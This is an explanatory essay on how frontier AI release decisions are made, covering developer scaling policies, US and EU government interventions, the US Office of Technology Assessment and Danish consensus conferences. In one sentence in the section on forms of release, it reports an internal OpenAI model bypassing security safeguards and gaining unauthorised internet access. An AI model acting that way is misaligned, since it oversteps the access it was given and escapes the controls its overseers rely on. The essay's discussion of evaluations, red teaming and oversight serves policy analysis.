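# Participatory technology assessment and the release of frontier AI models

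## What is decided when a frontier AI model is released, and who decides?

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform a decision about it. It began as expert advice to legislators. In participatory technology assessment, lay citizens or the groups a technology will affect also take part in the judgement.

Four traditions have shaped technology assessment. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995, employed experts who wrote long studies of policy options. In a Danish consensus conference, a panel of lay people sets the questions, hears experts in public and writes a joint report. A citizens' jury is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who hear witnesses on a set question and give a verdict with reasons. Constructive technology assessment, a Dutch approach, uses assessment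 to inform design while the technology is still being developed.

At present, a few companies decide whether to release, restrict or withhold advanced AI models. They rely largely on evidence they produce themselves, and their new models come out within months of one another. What, if anything, citizens or assessors could add through these methods depends on what the decision consists of and who makes it today.

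### Models, tests and thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Most are large language models, which companies train on huge quantities of text. Once trained, they can write, program, answer questions and, with access to other software, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Leading developers include Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

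A model's abilities emerge in training instead of being programmed one by one, so the developer has to find out afterwards what they are. It uses capability evaluations, which test what a model can do and especially what harm it could help cause. Some are automatic and score the model on a bank of questions or programming tasks. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. In an uplift trial, testers measure how much further people get on a task with the model than without it.

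Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a document that comes with a major new model and describes its abilities, behaviour in tests and safeguards. One from April 2026 runs to about 245 pages. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, that triggers safeguards or stops a release. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

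### Forms of release

In a release decision, a developer chooses whether to make a model available, to whom and on what conditions. Developers can choose from four forms of release, which differ most in how much of the release the developer can later reverse.

A company uses a new model internally weeks or months before launching it, and outsiders seldom notice. Employees work with the model and let it act on the company's own systems. The company can switch the model off at any time, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A strong model can also speed up research on the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model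 that advances the frontier before using it for such research, a measure that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls an experiment.

In a trusted-partner release, selected organisations get access before, or instead of, the public. The developer knows who they are, binds them by contract and can cut off any of them, though they keep what they have learned from the model.

The public usually uses a frontier model by sending requests to an online service, while the model's parameters (the numbers set in training that make up the model) stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can therefore filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, add safeguards later and withdraw the model. By the time it is withdrawn, however, businesses may depend on it, and people may already have obtained harmful output.

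In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training its safeguards away. The developer can take the file off its website but cannot recall copies that others have made, so whoever approves the release cannot reverse it.

### Five judgements inside one decision

Any release decision involves five judgements. They require different kinds of knowledge, and a body well placed to make one may have no special claim to make another.

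1. What can the model do? This is a matter of measurement and mostly of expertise, though it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.
2. What harm could follow? The answer depends on people as much as on the model: who would get access, what they would attempt, and how good the defences against them are.
3. How much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit? No test settles this. Somebody has to compare unlike things, such as faster repair of software and more attacks on it, and to say who may expose whom to a danger.
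4. What conditions should go with the release? They range from a list of approved users to filters, monitoring and limits on what the model may do.
5. When should someone review the decision, or withdraw the model? A release that looked sensible on the evidence of one month may look reckless a month later.

These five questions are easy to conflate. Anyone who calls a model "safe to release" answers at least the first three at once, usually without saying what risk they consider acceptable.

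### How Anthropic came to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model it had decided not to offer to the public. The section headed "Release decision process" describes the decision from early training to the choice of partners.

The first gate (a point that a project may not pass without a named body's approval) came before anyone outside Anthropic had regular use of the model. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own computer systems when staff used it. For the first time, the company therefore arranged a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, to check whether the model behaved as its developers intended. The review went well, and staff got an early version on 24 February.

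In testing, Anthropic then found what it describes as a striking leap in cyber capabilities. The model could independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. The same skill can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic decided to give the model to a small number of organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, under a programme called Project Glasswing that restricts its use to cybersecurity. The card was published six weeks after internal use began.

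The card supports its judgement about what the model can do with direct evidence on computer attacks, which Anthropic watched the model carry out. The evidence on other capabilities is weaker. In one trial, people with doctorates in biology used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons. But Anthropic admits that many of its objectively scored tests had become too easy for the model, so it had to rely on performance trends and its staff's impressions. It also admits finding oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model as well, and Anthropic included their results in its own assessment.

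Anthropic judged catastrophic risk from the model to be low, and it expected the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to stay low even under general release. But it also judged that broad access could speed up attacks on software, and it withheld the model for that reason. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is the company's main set of rules on dangerous models, and it would not have prevented the company from selling this one.

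Anthropic therefore decided at its own discretion what risk was acceptable. Its stated reason, to put defence first, is a good one. In the section on the release decision, it does not explain what the excluded organisations would lose or how long a head start the defenders needed. Nor does it set a date or condition for widening access, though it says the findings will inform the release of later Claude models and their safeguards. A participatory assessment would have contributed most on these points, which the card covers in the least detail.

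### The companies' own rules

Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This made both development and deployment conditional on safeguards, although Anthropic itself set the condition and decided whether it had been met.

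A rewrite in February 2026 replaced it. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, therefore lists, for each threshold, the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever others do and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic (2026) made explicit in its notes on an April revision that it remains free to pause at any time, but the policy now requires it to hold back only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. If, for instance, Anthropic has or is about to have a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment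 as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Outside those situations, the company mainly owes an explanation. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, in which it must state whether, and if so why, it believes the benefits justify the risks (a "risk-benefit determination"). It must also publish a risk analysis of any new public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

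Specialists on Anthropic's staff assess the risks and draft the report, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders then criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, give final approval and decide on any plans for development or deployment that follow from the report. After making these decisions, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects part of the board. However, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers already pose.

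Outside experts review some of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but they have no power to hold back a model. Anthropic must commission an external review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Reviewers see a nearly complete text, have 30 days to comment, and may publish their disagreement.

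The company also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared two Anthropic documents dated a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing to investors, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner is right that both can be true, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about a trend. Still, this is awkward for a threshold that is supposed to trigger outside scrutiny. Although the company set the threshold in advance, deciding whether it had been met took a good deal of interpretation.

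Anthropic's two main rivals structure their frameworks similarly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

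Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels", including levels for cyberattack and harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, before an external launch. Both rivals thus had a threshold for cyberattack. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattack as such, which helps explain why Anthropic had to decide on Mythos Preview outside its own rules.

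In all three, the developer's employees do most of the measuring, and its executives or internal committees decide what is acceptable. This matters more than the differences among the three. It need not make the developers lax. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, improve. It had also delayed the first stage of training for its next generation by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. Both steps put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, since, as Amodei noted, the American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But Anthropic made these decisions itself and can reverse them.

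### The state's part in the United States

The American government formally entered the process on 2 June 2026, when President Trump issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency would use the measurements to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which developers and the government would choose together.

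The 30 days end at the partner release rather than the public one, so the government may see a model well before ordinary users do. Whether a model is dangerous enough to qualify depends only on its cyber capabilities, so a model that was alarming in biology alone would not meet the definition. Under the order, these provisions also cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

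Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The models had been public for three days. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the company could not easily tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight. Anthropic could cut off access worldwide within hours because it hosted the models. The same order would have come too late for an open-weight model, because users would already have downloaded copies.

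The government feared that users could get round the models' safeguards, and two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June, the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to the letter reported by Fortune (2026). On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted. According to MeriTalk, the company had agreed to stronger safeguards and wider cooperation with the government. Bove (2026) reported the return of global access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In under three weeks, the government had overridden a company's judgement of acceptable risk, set new conditions and reviewed the result.

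Rozenshtein found the legal authority for this plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog is more doubtful about its legality. The essay notes that the letter required a licence for the models themselves, while the export rules depend on whether there is a "release" of controlled technology, and the bureau that administers those rules has held that potential access alone is not a release.

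Whatever the law, the episode changed what "voluntary" means. Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model before launch and worked with it to reduce the risks, but the government imposed controls anyway. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) asked how voluntary the review really is. OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the government now decided which companies and agencies got early access, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that it approves releases. That may be formally correct, but so soon after the June shutdown, a request from the same government carries weight even without a formal approval process. *The Many Open Questions*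 (Conner, 2026) accordingly calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but the White House did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, or whether a participating developer may also share its models with foreign governments.

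### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act sets published duties for developers, and the regulator steps in mostly after release. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to launch. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

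Legally, the Commission can remake all five judgements after the developer has made them. In practice, its power is strongest over conditions and withdrawal, and is most effective for models that run as a service. The Commission can order a developer to take an open-weight model off the market, but it cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded. The law itself draws on developers' voluntary frameworks, which, according to GovAI, served as a foundation for the AI Act and for the state laws on frontier AI in California and New York.

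### Where the public comes in

Citizens take no part in the decision about a particular model under any of these procedures, though they can read about it afterwards. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees see the final Risk Report without redactions, while the public gets a version without the material the company considers sensitive. The external reviewers must have significant experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, a sensible requirement for their task but one that excludes nearly everyone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to representing wider interests, but its trustees are not accountable to an electorate.

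The public has more influence through legislatures. Elected representatives wrote the duties in the European, Californian and New York laws, and voters can replace those representatives. This influence affects the procedure a developer must follow, but rarely the decision to release a particular model.

In Washington, the public lacks even the usual chance to comment. When a US agency makes a regulation in the usual way, it publishes a draft, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass this process and the accountability it brings. The classified benchmarks and unpublished framework support his argument.

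Current proposals for reform would not change this much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for a law built on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He does not include public participation. Anthropic and a White House accord of September 2026 promise a larger role for the evaluators, who are also specialists.

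The need for secrecy justifies some of the exclusion. A benchmark that records which attacks a model can carry out would help attackers, so it would be unwise to give it to a panel in open session. Secrecy is a much weaker reason to exclude people from the judgement about acceptable risk. When Anthropic chose to serve the maintainers of important software first, it also chose to let others wait. In the June order, President Trump named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators whom agencies should help to obtain defensive tools, which was a choice about whose protection deserves attention. Both choices may well be right, but it was a company's executives and a president's staff who decided who carries a risk and who gets a benefit.

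## How did the US Office of Technology Assessment work, and why was it closed?

Of the four traditions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave ordinary citizens the smallest role. But it was a permanent part of a national legislature, and for two decades it examined disputed technologies independently of the companies that made them and the presidents who wanted them.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

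In the 1960s, the executive branch proposed many of the technical programmes on which Congress voted and supplied many of the experts who testified for them. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often had to rely on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its funding. In the 1972 debate on creating the office, Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. He wanted advisers who answered to Congress and could help it question those experts and propose alternatives. Frontier AI developers are now in much the same position as the agencies, because they propose a release and supply most of the evidence about it.

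Technology assessment grew out of concern about environmental damage, but Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, concludes that the Office of Technology Assessment was created mainly out of a desire for advice independent of the executive branch. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 tasked the office with providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technologies. According to the office's last annual report, its board first met in April 1973, and the office began work in January 1974.

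### From request to report

Twelve members of Congress governed the office through a Technology Assessment Board. Six came from each chamber and six from each party, and the chair passed between the House and the Senate every two years. The board appointed a director, who served a term of up to six years and sat on the board without a vote.

Under the act, which is still in the U.S. Code (2000), a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could request an assessment. A chair could also ask on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee. In practice, most requests came from the chair and the senior minority member together, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*. Staff checked whether the office had the means to do the work and whether interest in it was broad and bipartisan. The board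 then decided whether to go ahead.

A small team ran each project, typically a director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, and hired outside experts to do large parts of the analysis. The office also set up an advisory panel for every major study, usually with 12 to 20 members from science, industry, labour and consumer groups. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. The office wanted to hear the panel members' disagreements and did not ask them to agree, and it kept responsibility for the conclusions itself. Up to 100 outside reviewers might then read the draft. The director then approved the report, and the board authorised its release to Congress and the public.

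The OTA's reports described policy options and the likely results of each, but did not recommend one. This suited members of Congress who wanted that information but preferred to choose for themselves.

A full assessment took one to two years. In the mid-1980s, assessments ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000 on average, and the office finished 15 to 20 a year. By the end, the office had a staff of about 200, two-thirds of them researchers. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995. It produced about 750 publications in all, including background papers, technical memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

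### The dispute over missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defences that could destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". OTA expected Congress to ask about the programme, so it commissioned a paper from Ashton Carter, a physicist and former OTA employee who later became secretary of defense.

Most of the weapons under discussion existed only on paper, so Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, reasoned from general properties that were unlikely to change. The defence had to hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it could release its warheads and decoys. The American MX missile burned for about three minutes and reached 200 kilometres. But studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile of about the same size, with a payload a quarter smaller,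 could finish burning in under a minute at 80 to 90 kilometres. At that height the atmosphere would still block some of the proposed beams. The Soviet Union could therefore defeat much of the defence by redesigning its missiles, however much American lasers improved.

Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". He left open whether a partial defence would be worth having. He wrote that to judge this, the public and policymakers would need a precise statement of its purpose, an assessment of whether the technology could achieve that purpose, and a comparison of the benefits with the side effects. He had full access to secret material but published an unclassified paper, explaining that the physics was well known and the designs were still too vague for secret details to matter.

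When the work was half done, Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, both on the Foreign Relations Committee, asked OTA to publish it in time for a hearing. Pressler released it on 24 April 1984. The next day OTA's director, John Gibbons, read long passages from it to the committee.

The most detailed account of what followed is *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a hostile report written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Warner reports that the Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, alleging "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Some senators suspected that the paper gave away classified material, and the Department of Energy was concerned about what it disclosed on an X-ray laser. Gibbons asked the physicist Charles Townes, a retired general and a former Pentagon official to review the paper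 and the Defense Department's criticisms. The three outsiders advised him to stand by the paper. Warner objects that all three were already unsympathetic to missile defence.

Warner is more persuasive about procedure. The paper cost $29,700, which was $300 less than the director could spend without the board's approval. Background papers also did not need the board's approval before publication, and its members received this one a day before Pressler released it. Politicians and commentators then treated a consultant's paper as OTA's official verdict. The faster route got evidence to a hearing on time, but OTA gave up the bipartisan approval that could have protected the office afterwards.

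A month before Carter's paper came out, the board had ordered a full assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*, which the Office of Technology Assessment published in September 1985. The assessment's advisory panel included both Carter and Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had signed a letter attacking Carter's paper. By Warner's count, opponents of the programme still outnumbered sympathisers on the panel by about four to one. The office said it meant to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate.

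Congress then used a spending law to require another study, asking in particular whether anyone could produce the software. The office finished a classified version in August 1987 but did not publish a public one until May 1988. The Defense Department refused to clear the last three chapters, on how an enemy might counter the system, so OTA could print only their tables of contents and main conclusions. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) judged that a first system might stop anywhere from a few to "a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads, and that dependable software would be very hard to develop because nobody could test it realistically. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported the finding more bluntly, saying that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used.

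Congress clearly used this work, since it held a hearing on the first paper and ordered the last by law, but it is much harder to show that the studies changed a vote. The same was true of most of the office's output. According to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, the office's reports had a clear, identifiable effect only occasionally.

### Why Congress closed it

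Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 and set out to cut the size of government, including Congress's own agencies. On 27 July 1995, House and Senate negotiators agreed to close OTA, Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. They left the 1972 act in place but ended OTA's funding, apart from $3.6 million to close the office. Critics had complained over the years of cost, slowness, duplication and bias, and some of these complaints are better founded than others.

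Cost is the weakest explanation for the closure. OTA's last full budget was about $33 million in 2019 dollars. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* puts the 2019 budget of the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, at $125 million, and that of Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office), at $589 million. Congress could also have saved money without ending OTA's work. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving that work into the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and about a third less money, but the final law did not include the transfer.

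The complaint about slowness has more merit. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after the decisions they were meant to inform. Supporters correctly reply that staff also gave briefings, testimony and short memoranda during the long studies, but the missile-defence paper shows that short work could also be risky. Under the office's first director, legislators said it produced too many short analyses, and under its second they accused it of concentrating on long-range studies and neglecting the committees' needs.

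Representative Ron Packard, who led the case for closure in the House, praised OTA's work but argued mainly that other agencies "do the same thing". The Senate Appropriations Committee called the purposes and methods of OTA and the Congressional Research Service "quite different" and thought that merging them would harm the Research Service. The closure left a large gap, which supports the committee's view that others were not doing the same work. Congress used the National Academies, a body of scientists that advises government, somewhat more for a time, but its use then fell back to the earlier level. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had produced 16 by April 2020, about as many as OTA used to complete in a year.

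Bias is harder to test because it can affect the choice of subjects as well as the findings. Committee chairs made most of the requests, and until 1995 Democrats chaired every House committee, so the choice of subjects probably did favour Democratic concerns. Representative Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". But a sound finding can look partisan when it counts against a programme that one party favours. The evidence so far supports Carter on the central technical question, since nobody has built a near-perfect defence against a large nuclear attack.

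None of these complaints explains why Congress closed the office in 1995 and not earlier. Critics had made all of them by the mid-1980s, yet Congress kept increasing OTA's budget, which peaked in real terms in 1992. In the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Technology booms as congressional scrutiny withers* (2026), Granger Morgan, an engineer who has written on scientific advice to Congress, says that OTA "got into trouble" partly because of its prominent work on Star Wars. That work may well have left a grudge, but Congress closed the office only after control passed to a party that had long distrusted it and promised to cut spending.

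### Neutrality, and the citizens who were not there

The political scientist Bruce Bimber explained OTA's caution in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). An adviser who serves one person, such as a president, can prosper by supporting that person's aims. OTA served dozens of committees across both chambers and parties, all with some say over its future. Helping one side win an argument would make enemies who could later vote against its budget. In Bimber's account, neutrality was therefore a survival strategy as well as a professional ideal, and OTA learned it after the early quarrels over Kennedy's influence.

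The strategy worked for a long time, but it had a drawback. In a profile collected in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, Representative George Brown, a Democrat on the office's board, called the habit of presenting every point of view "both a strength and a weakness". Members of Congress can find a neutral report useful without needing it to win a debate or a vote. That may be one reason many of them praised the office in 1995 but too few fought hard enough to save it.

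Richard Sclove, an American advocate of citizen participation in technology policy, criticised OTA in a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. He argued that the office sometimes encouraged a false belief that policy analysis can be objective. Analysts have to decide which effects matter, which options to compare and what counts as a serious harm, and these decisions depend partly on values. He also criticised OTA for never developing a way to draw out the informed views of lay people and pass them on to Congress.

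Former staff rejected the charge that the office had left citizens out. One called it "outrageous" and said the office's process was "nothing if not participatory". The office counted nearly 5,000 outside panellists and workshop participants a year. Another former staff member, Fred Wood, called public participation one of the office's "bedrock principles", but admitted that it could be slow and still fall short of balance. The Congressional Research Service, which quotes him, adds that he meant participation by representatives of organised interest groups.

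Sclove and the staff were mostly talking about different people. The panel for the 1985 missile-defence study had 21 members, including executives from AT&T, Rockwell, Lockheed and Martin Marietta, weapons scientists, retired officers and Robert McNamara, a former secretary of defense. They disagreed sharply, but none of them was there as a member of the public, even though they were debating how to protect the public from nuclear attack. This evidence supports both Sclove's point about citizens and the staff's claim that they had listened to many outsiders.

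Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments*, likewise argue that traditional assessments missed many social and ethical questions, which made them less useful to decision-makers. They belong to the citizen-deliberation network that grew out of Sclove's proposals, so they have a stake in this argument.

### What Congress has now

GAO has gradually taken over part of OTA's job. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a unit for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, which began with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140, and has since passed 100. Besides assessing technology, the unit audits federal science programmes and advises on the cost and scheduling of large projects. As of 2020, it had no specific statute for its technology assessments and relied on instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. It also had no equivalent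 of OTA's board, on which legislators from both parties chose the studies and shared responsibility for publishing them.

GAO published a broad technology assessment of AI in 2018 and, in 2021, a framework for checking the AI systems that federal agencies use. In *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), GAO found it hard to say anything definite about the risks, partly because the technology was changing fast and developers did not disclose some key technical information.

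Reviving OTA would take little new legislation because the 1972 act remains in force, but Congress would have to fund the office and appoint a board. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the Senate removed the money. In the same Congress, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to update the office, but it did not become law. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended in 2019 that Congress strengthen GAO and the Congressional Research Service and appoint a science and technology adviser. The academy did not assess a revival of OTA because Congress had chosen for more than two decades not to have the office. In April 2026, the Center for Study of Responsive Law was still arguing for OTA's revival.

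### What would carry over to model releases

OTA's board is the part most worth copying. The executive branch now runs the classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and has not published its framework for early access, so Congress is short of independent evidence, as it was before 1972. Experts who answered to legislators of both parties could examine the executive branch's evidence, and a board split evenly between the parties would make their findings harder to dismiss as partisan. But the board would have to approve everything the office published, including the quick papers.

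OTA's practice of comparing options would also suit decisions about releasing AI models. For Claude Mythos Preview, a team using this approach could have compared general release, access for selected partners, and partner access with a fixed date for widening it. For each option, the team could have estimated who would be protected, who would remain exposed and for how long. Anthropic's published account of its decision left out most of this. Even an OTA-style analysis would have been incomplete, because OTA's reports to Congress did not cover how an informed public would weigh those consequences.

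A revived office would have trouble getting evidence. OTA's statute bars it from running laboratories or test facilities, so it would probably have to rely on contractors, government testers or the developers for capability evaluations. Executive agencies must give it information on request, but companies have no such general duty. OTA's board can subpoena documents and witnesses, though it never did, according to *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, a Statecraft interview about how the office worked. An office that studied frontier models might need to use that power, because private companies hold most of the evidence it would want.

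A full OTA assessment usually took one to two years. Several AI models can be released and replaced in that time, so the method is better suited to lasting questions, such as who should get early access to models that can attack software, than to decisions about releasing a particular model.

Above all, OTA had no power to stop a technology, though its board could stop a report. Four years after Carter's paper, the Pentagon was still planning to deploy missile defences in phases. Congress could at least have acted on the office's advice by cutting the programme's funds. Congress does not fund the development of Claude or ChatGPT, so to act on similar advice about a frontier model it would have to pass a law or persuade the developer.

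## How does a Danish consensus conference work, and has it changed decisions?

The Danish Board of Technology asked ordinary citizens to assess technologies and brought in experts to answer their questions, whereas OTA asked experts and organised groups to make assessments for Congress. The Danish parliament founded the board in 1986, after years of public argument over nuclear energy, biotechnology and computing, to advise its members and encourage public debate.

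The Danish consensus conference adapts an American method. In 1977 the US National Institutes of Health began holding conferences at which medical experts tried to settle disputed questions, starting with screening for breast cancer. The Danes replaced the experts with lay citizens and took on subjects well outside medicine (Guston 1998, *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*).

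### From a suggestion to a report

Each year the board invited members of parliament, organisations, businesses and citizens to suggest topics. It received 172 suggestions for 2002. According to Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, the board's governors shortlisted 20, staff found out what others were already doing on each, and the governors then chose six or seven projects. One or two of these usually became consensus conferences. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, reports that the board thought the method worked best on subjects that were topical, controversial and clearly bounded, and that involved a lot of expert knowledge.

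Members of parliament sometimes asked for a conference, but the board usually initiated it. Unlike an OTA team, a Danish panel therefore often had no legislators waiting for its answer.

An outside planning group supervises each conference, including the choice of citizens and facilitators, the briefing material and the list of possible witnesses. Its members are usually academics, people experienced in running public participation, and the least partisan experts the organisers can find. Some planning groups also include interest groups. This gives those groups a chance to steer the project, though Hendriks found that including them can also win their support.

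The board used to recruit lay panels by advertising in newspapers. Volunteers wrote a letter about their background and their reasons for applying, and the board picked about 15 who roughly reflected the Danish population and had no special knowledge of the subject or stake in it. Hendriks describes a later practice, in which organisers divide the population into groups, such as men and women, and draw people by lot from each. Panels have ranged from 10 to 25 members. A panel this small cannot represent a country statistically, and people who agree to give up eight days are probably more civic-minded than most.

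The panel first meets over two weekends. Members get to know one another, study the subject, write the conference's questions and choose witnesses from the planning group's list. Writing the questions is the panel's most valuable power. A developer might ask citizens only whether a model's safeguards were adequate, but a panel that wrote its own questions could also ask who would have to wait for access under a trusted-partner release, and why.

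The conference itself lasts four days. Its hearings are public, with room for an audience of 50 to 100, and often take place in a prominent building such as a parliament. For the first two days, witnesses answer the panel's questions. Between hearings the panel withdraws to clear up misunderstandings and draft further questions, and on the second day it cross-examines the witnesses together. A facilitator, who is not an expert on the subject either, helps the members work as a group. The panel spends the last two days writing a report, which it presents in public. At some conferences the witnesses may then respond, and the panel may revise its text.

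The panel's members have to agree on what the report says. Perko (2025), in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, distinguishes this from a majority vote or a negotiation, since the panel is supposed to reach a shared view by discussing reasons.

The board then sent the report to members of parliament, publicised it in the press and tried to arrange a meeting with the relevant committee. It also paid for local debates and supplied them with speakers and reading material. Hendriks points out that the Danish parliament had no duty to consider a panel's recommendations, although foreign admirers have often assumed that it did.

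The eight days of meetings are spread over about three months. Hendriks estimates that preparation takes another six to 18 months, although some early Danish conferences took about six months from start to finish. Even the quickest conference is slow compared with the pace at which new AI models are released. She estimates that a conference costs between $70,000 and $200,000, depending on travel and accommodation, which is well below the average cost of an OTA assessment.

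### What the Danish parliament did with the reports

Denmark had held at least 22 conferences by the time Hendriks wrote. The first, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund gene technology in animals under a research programme. In 1989 another panel considered using radiation to preserve food. Parliament then adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices, and Denmark kept to it.

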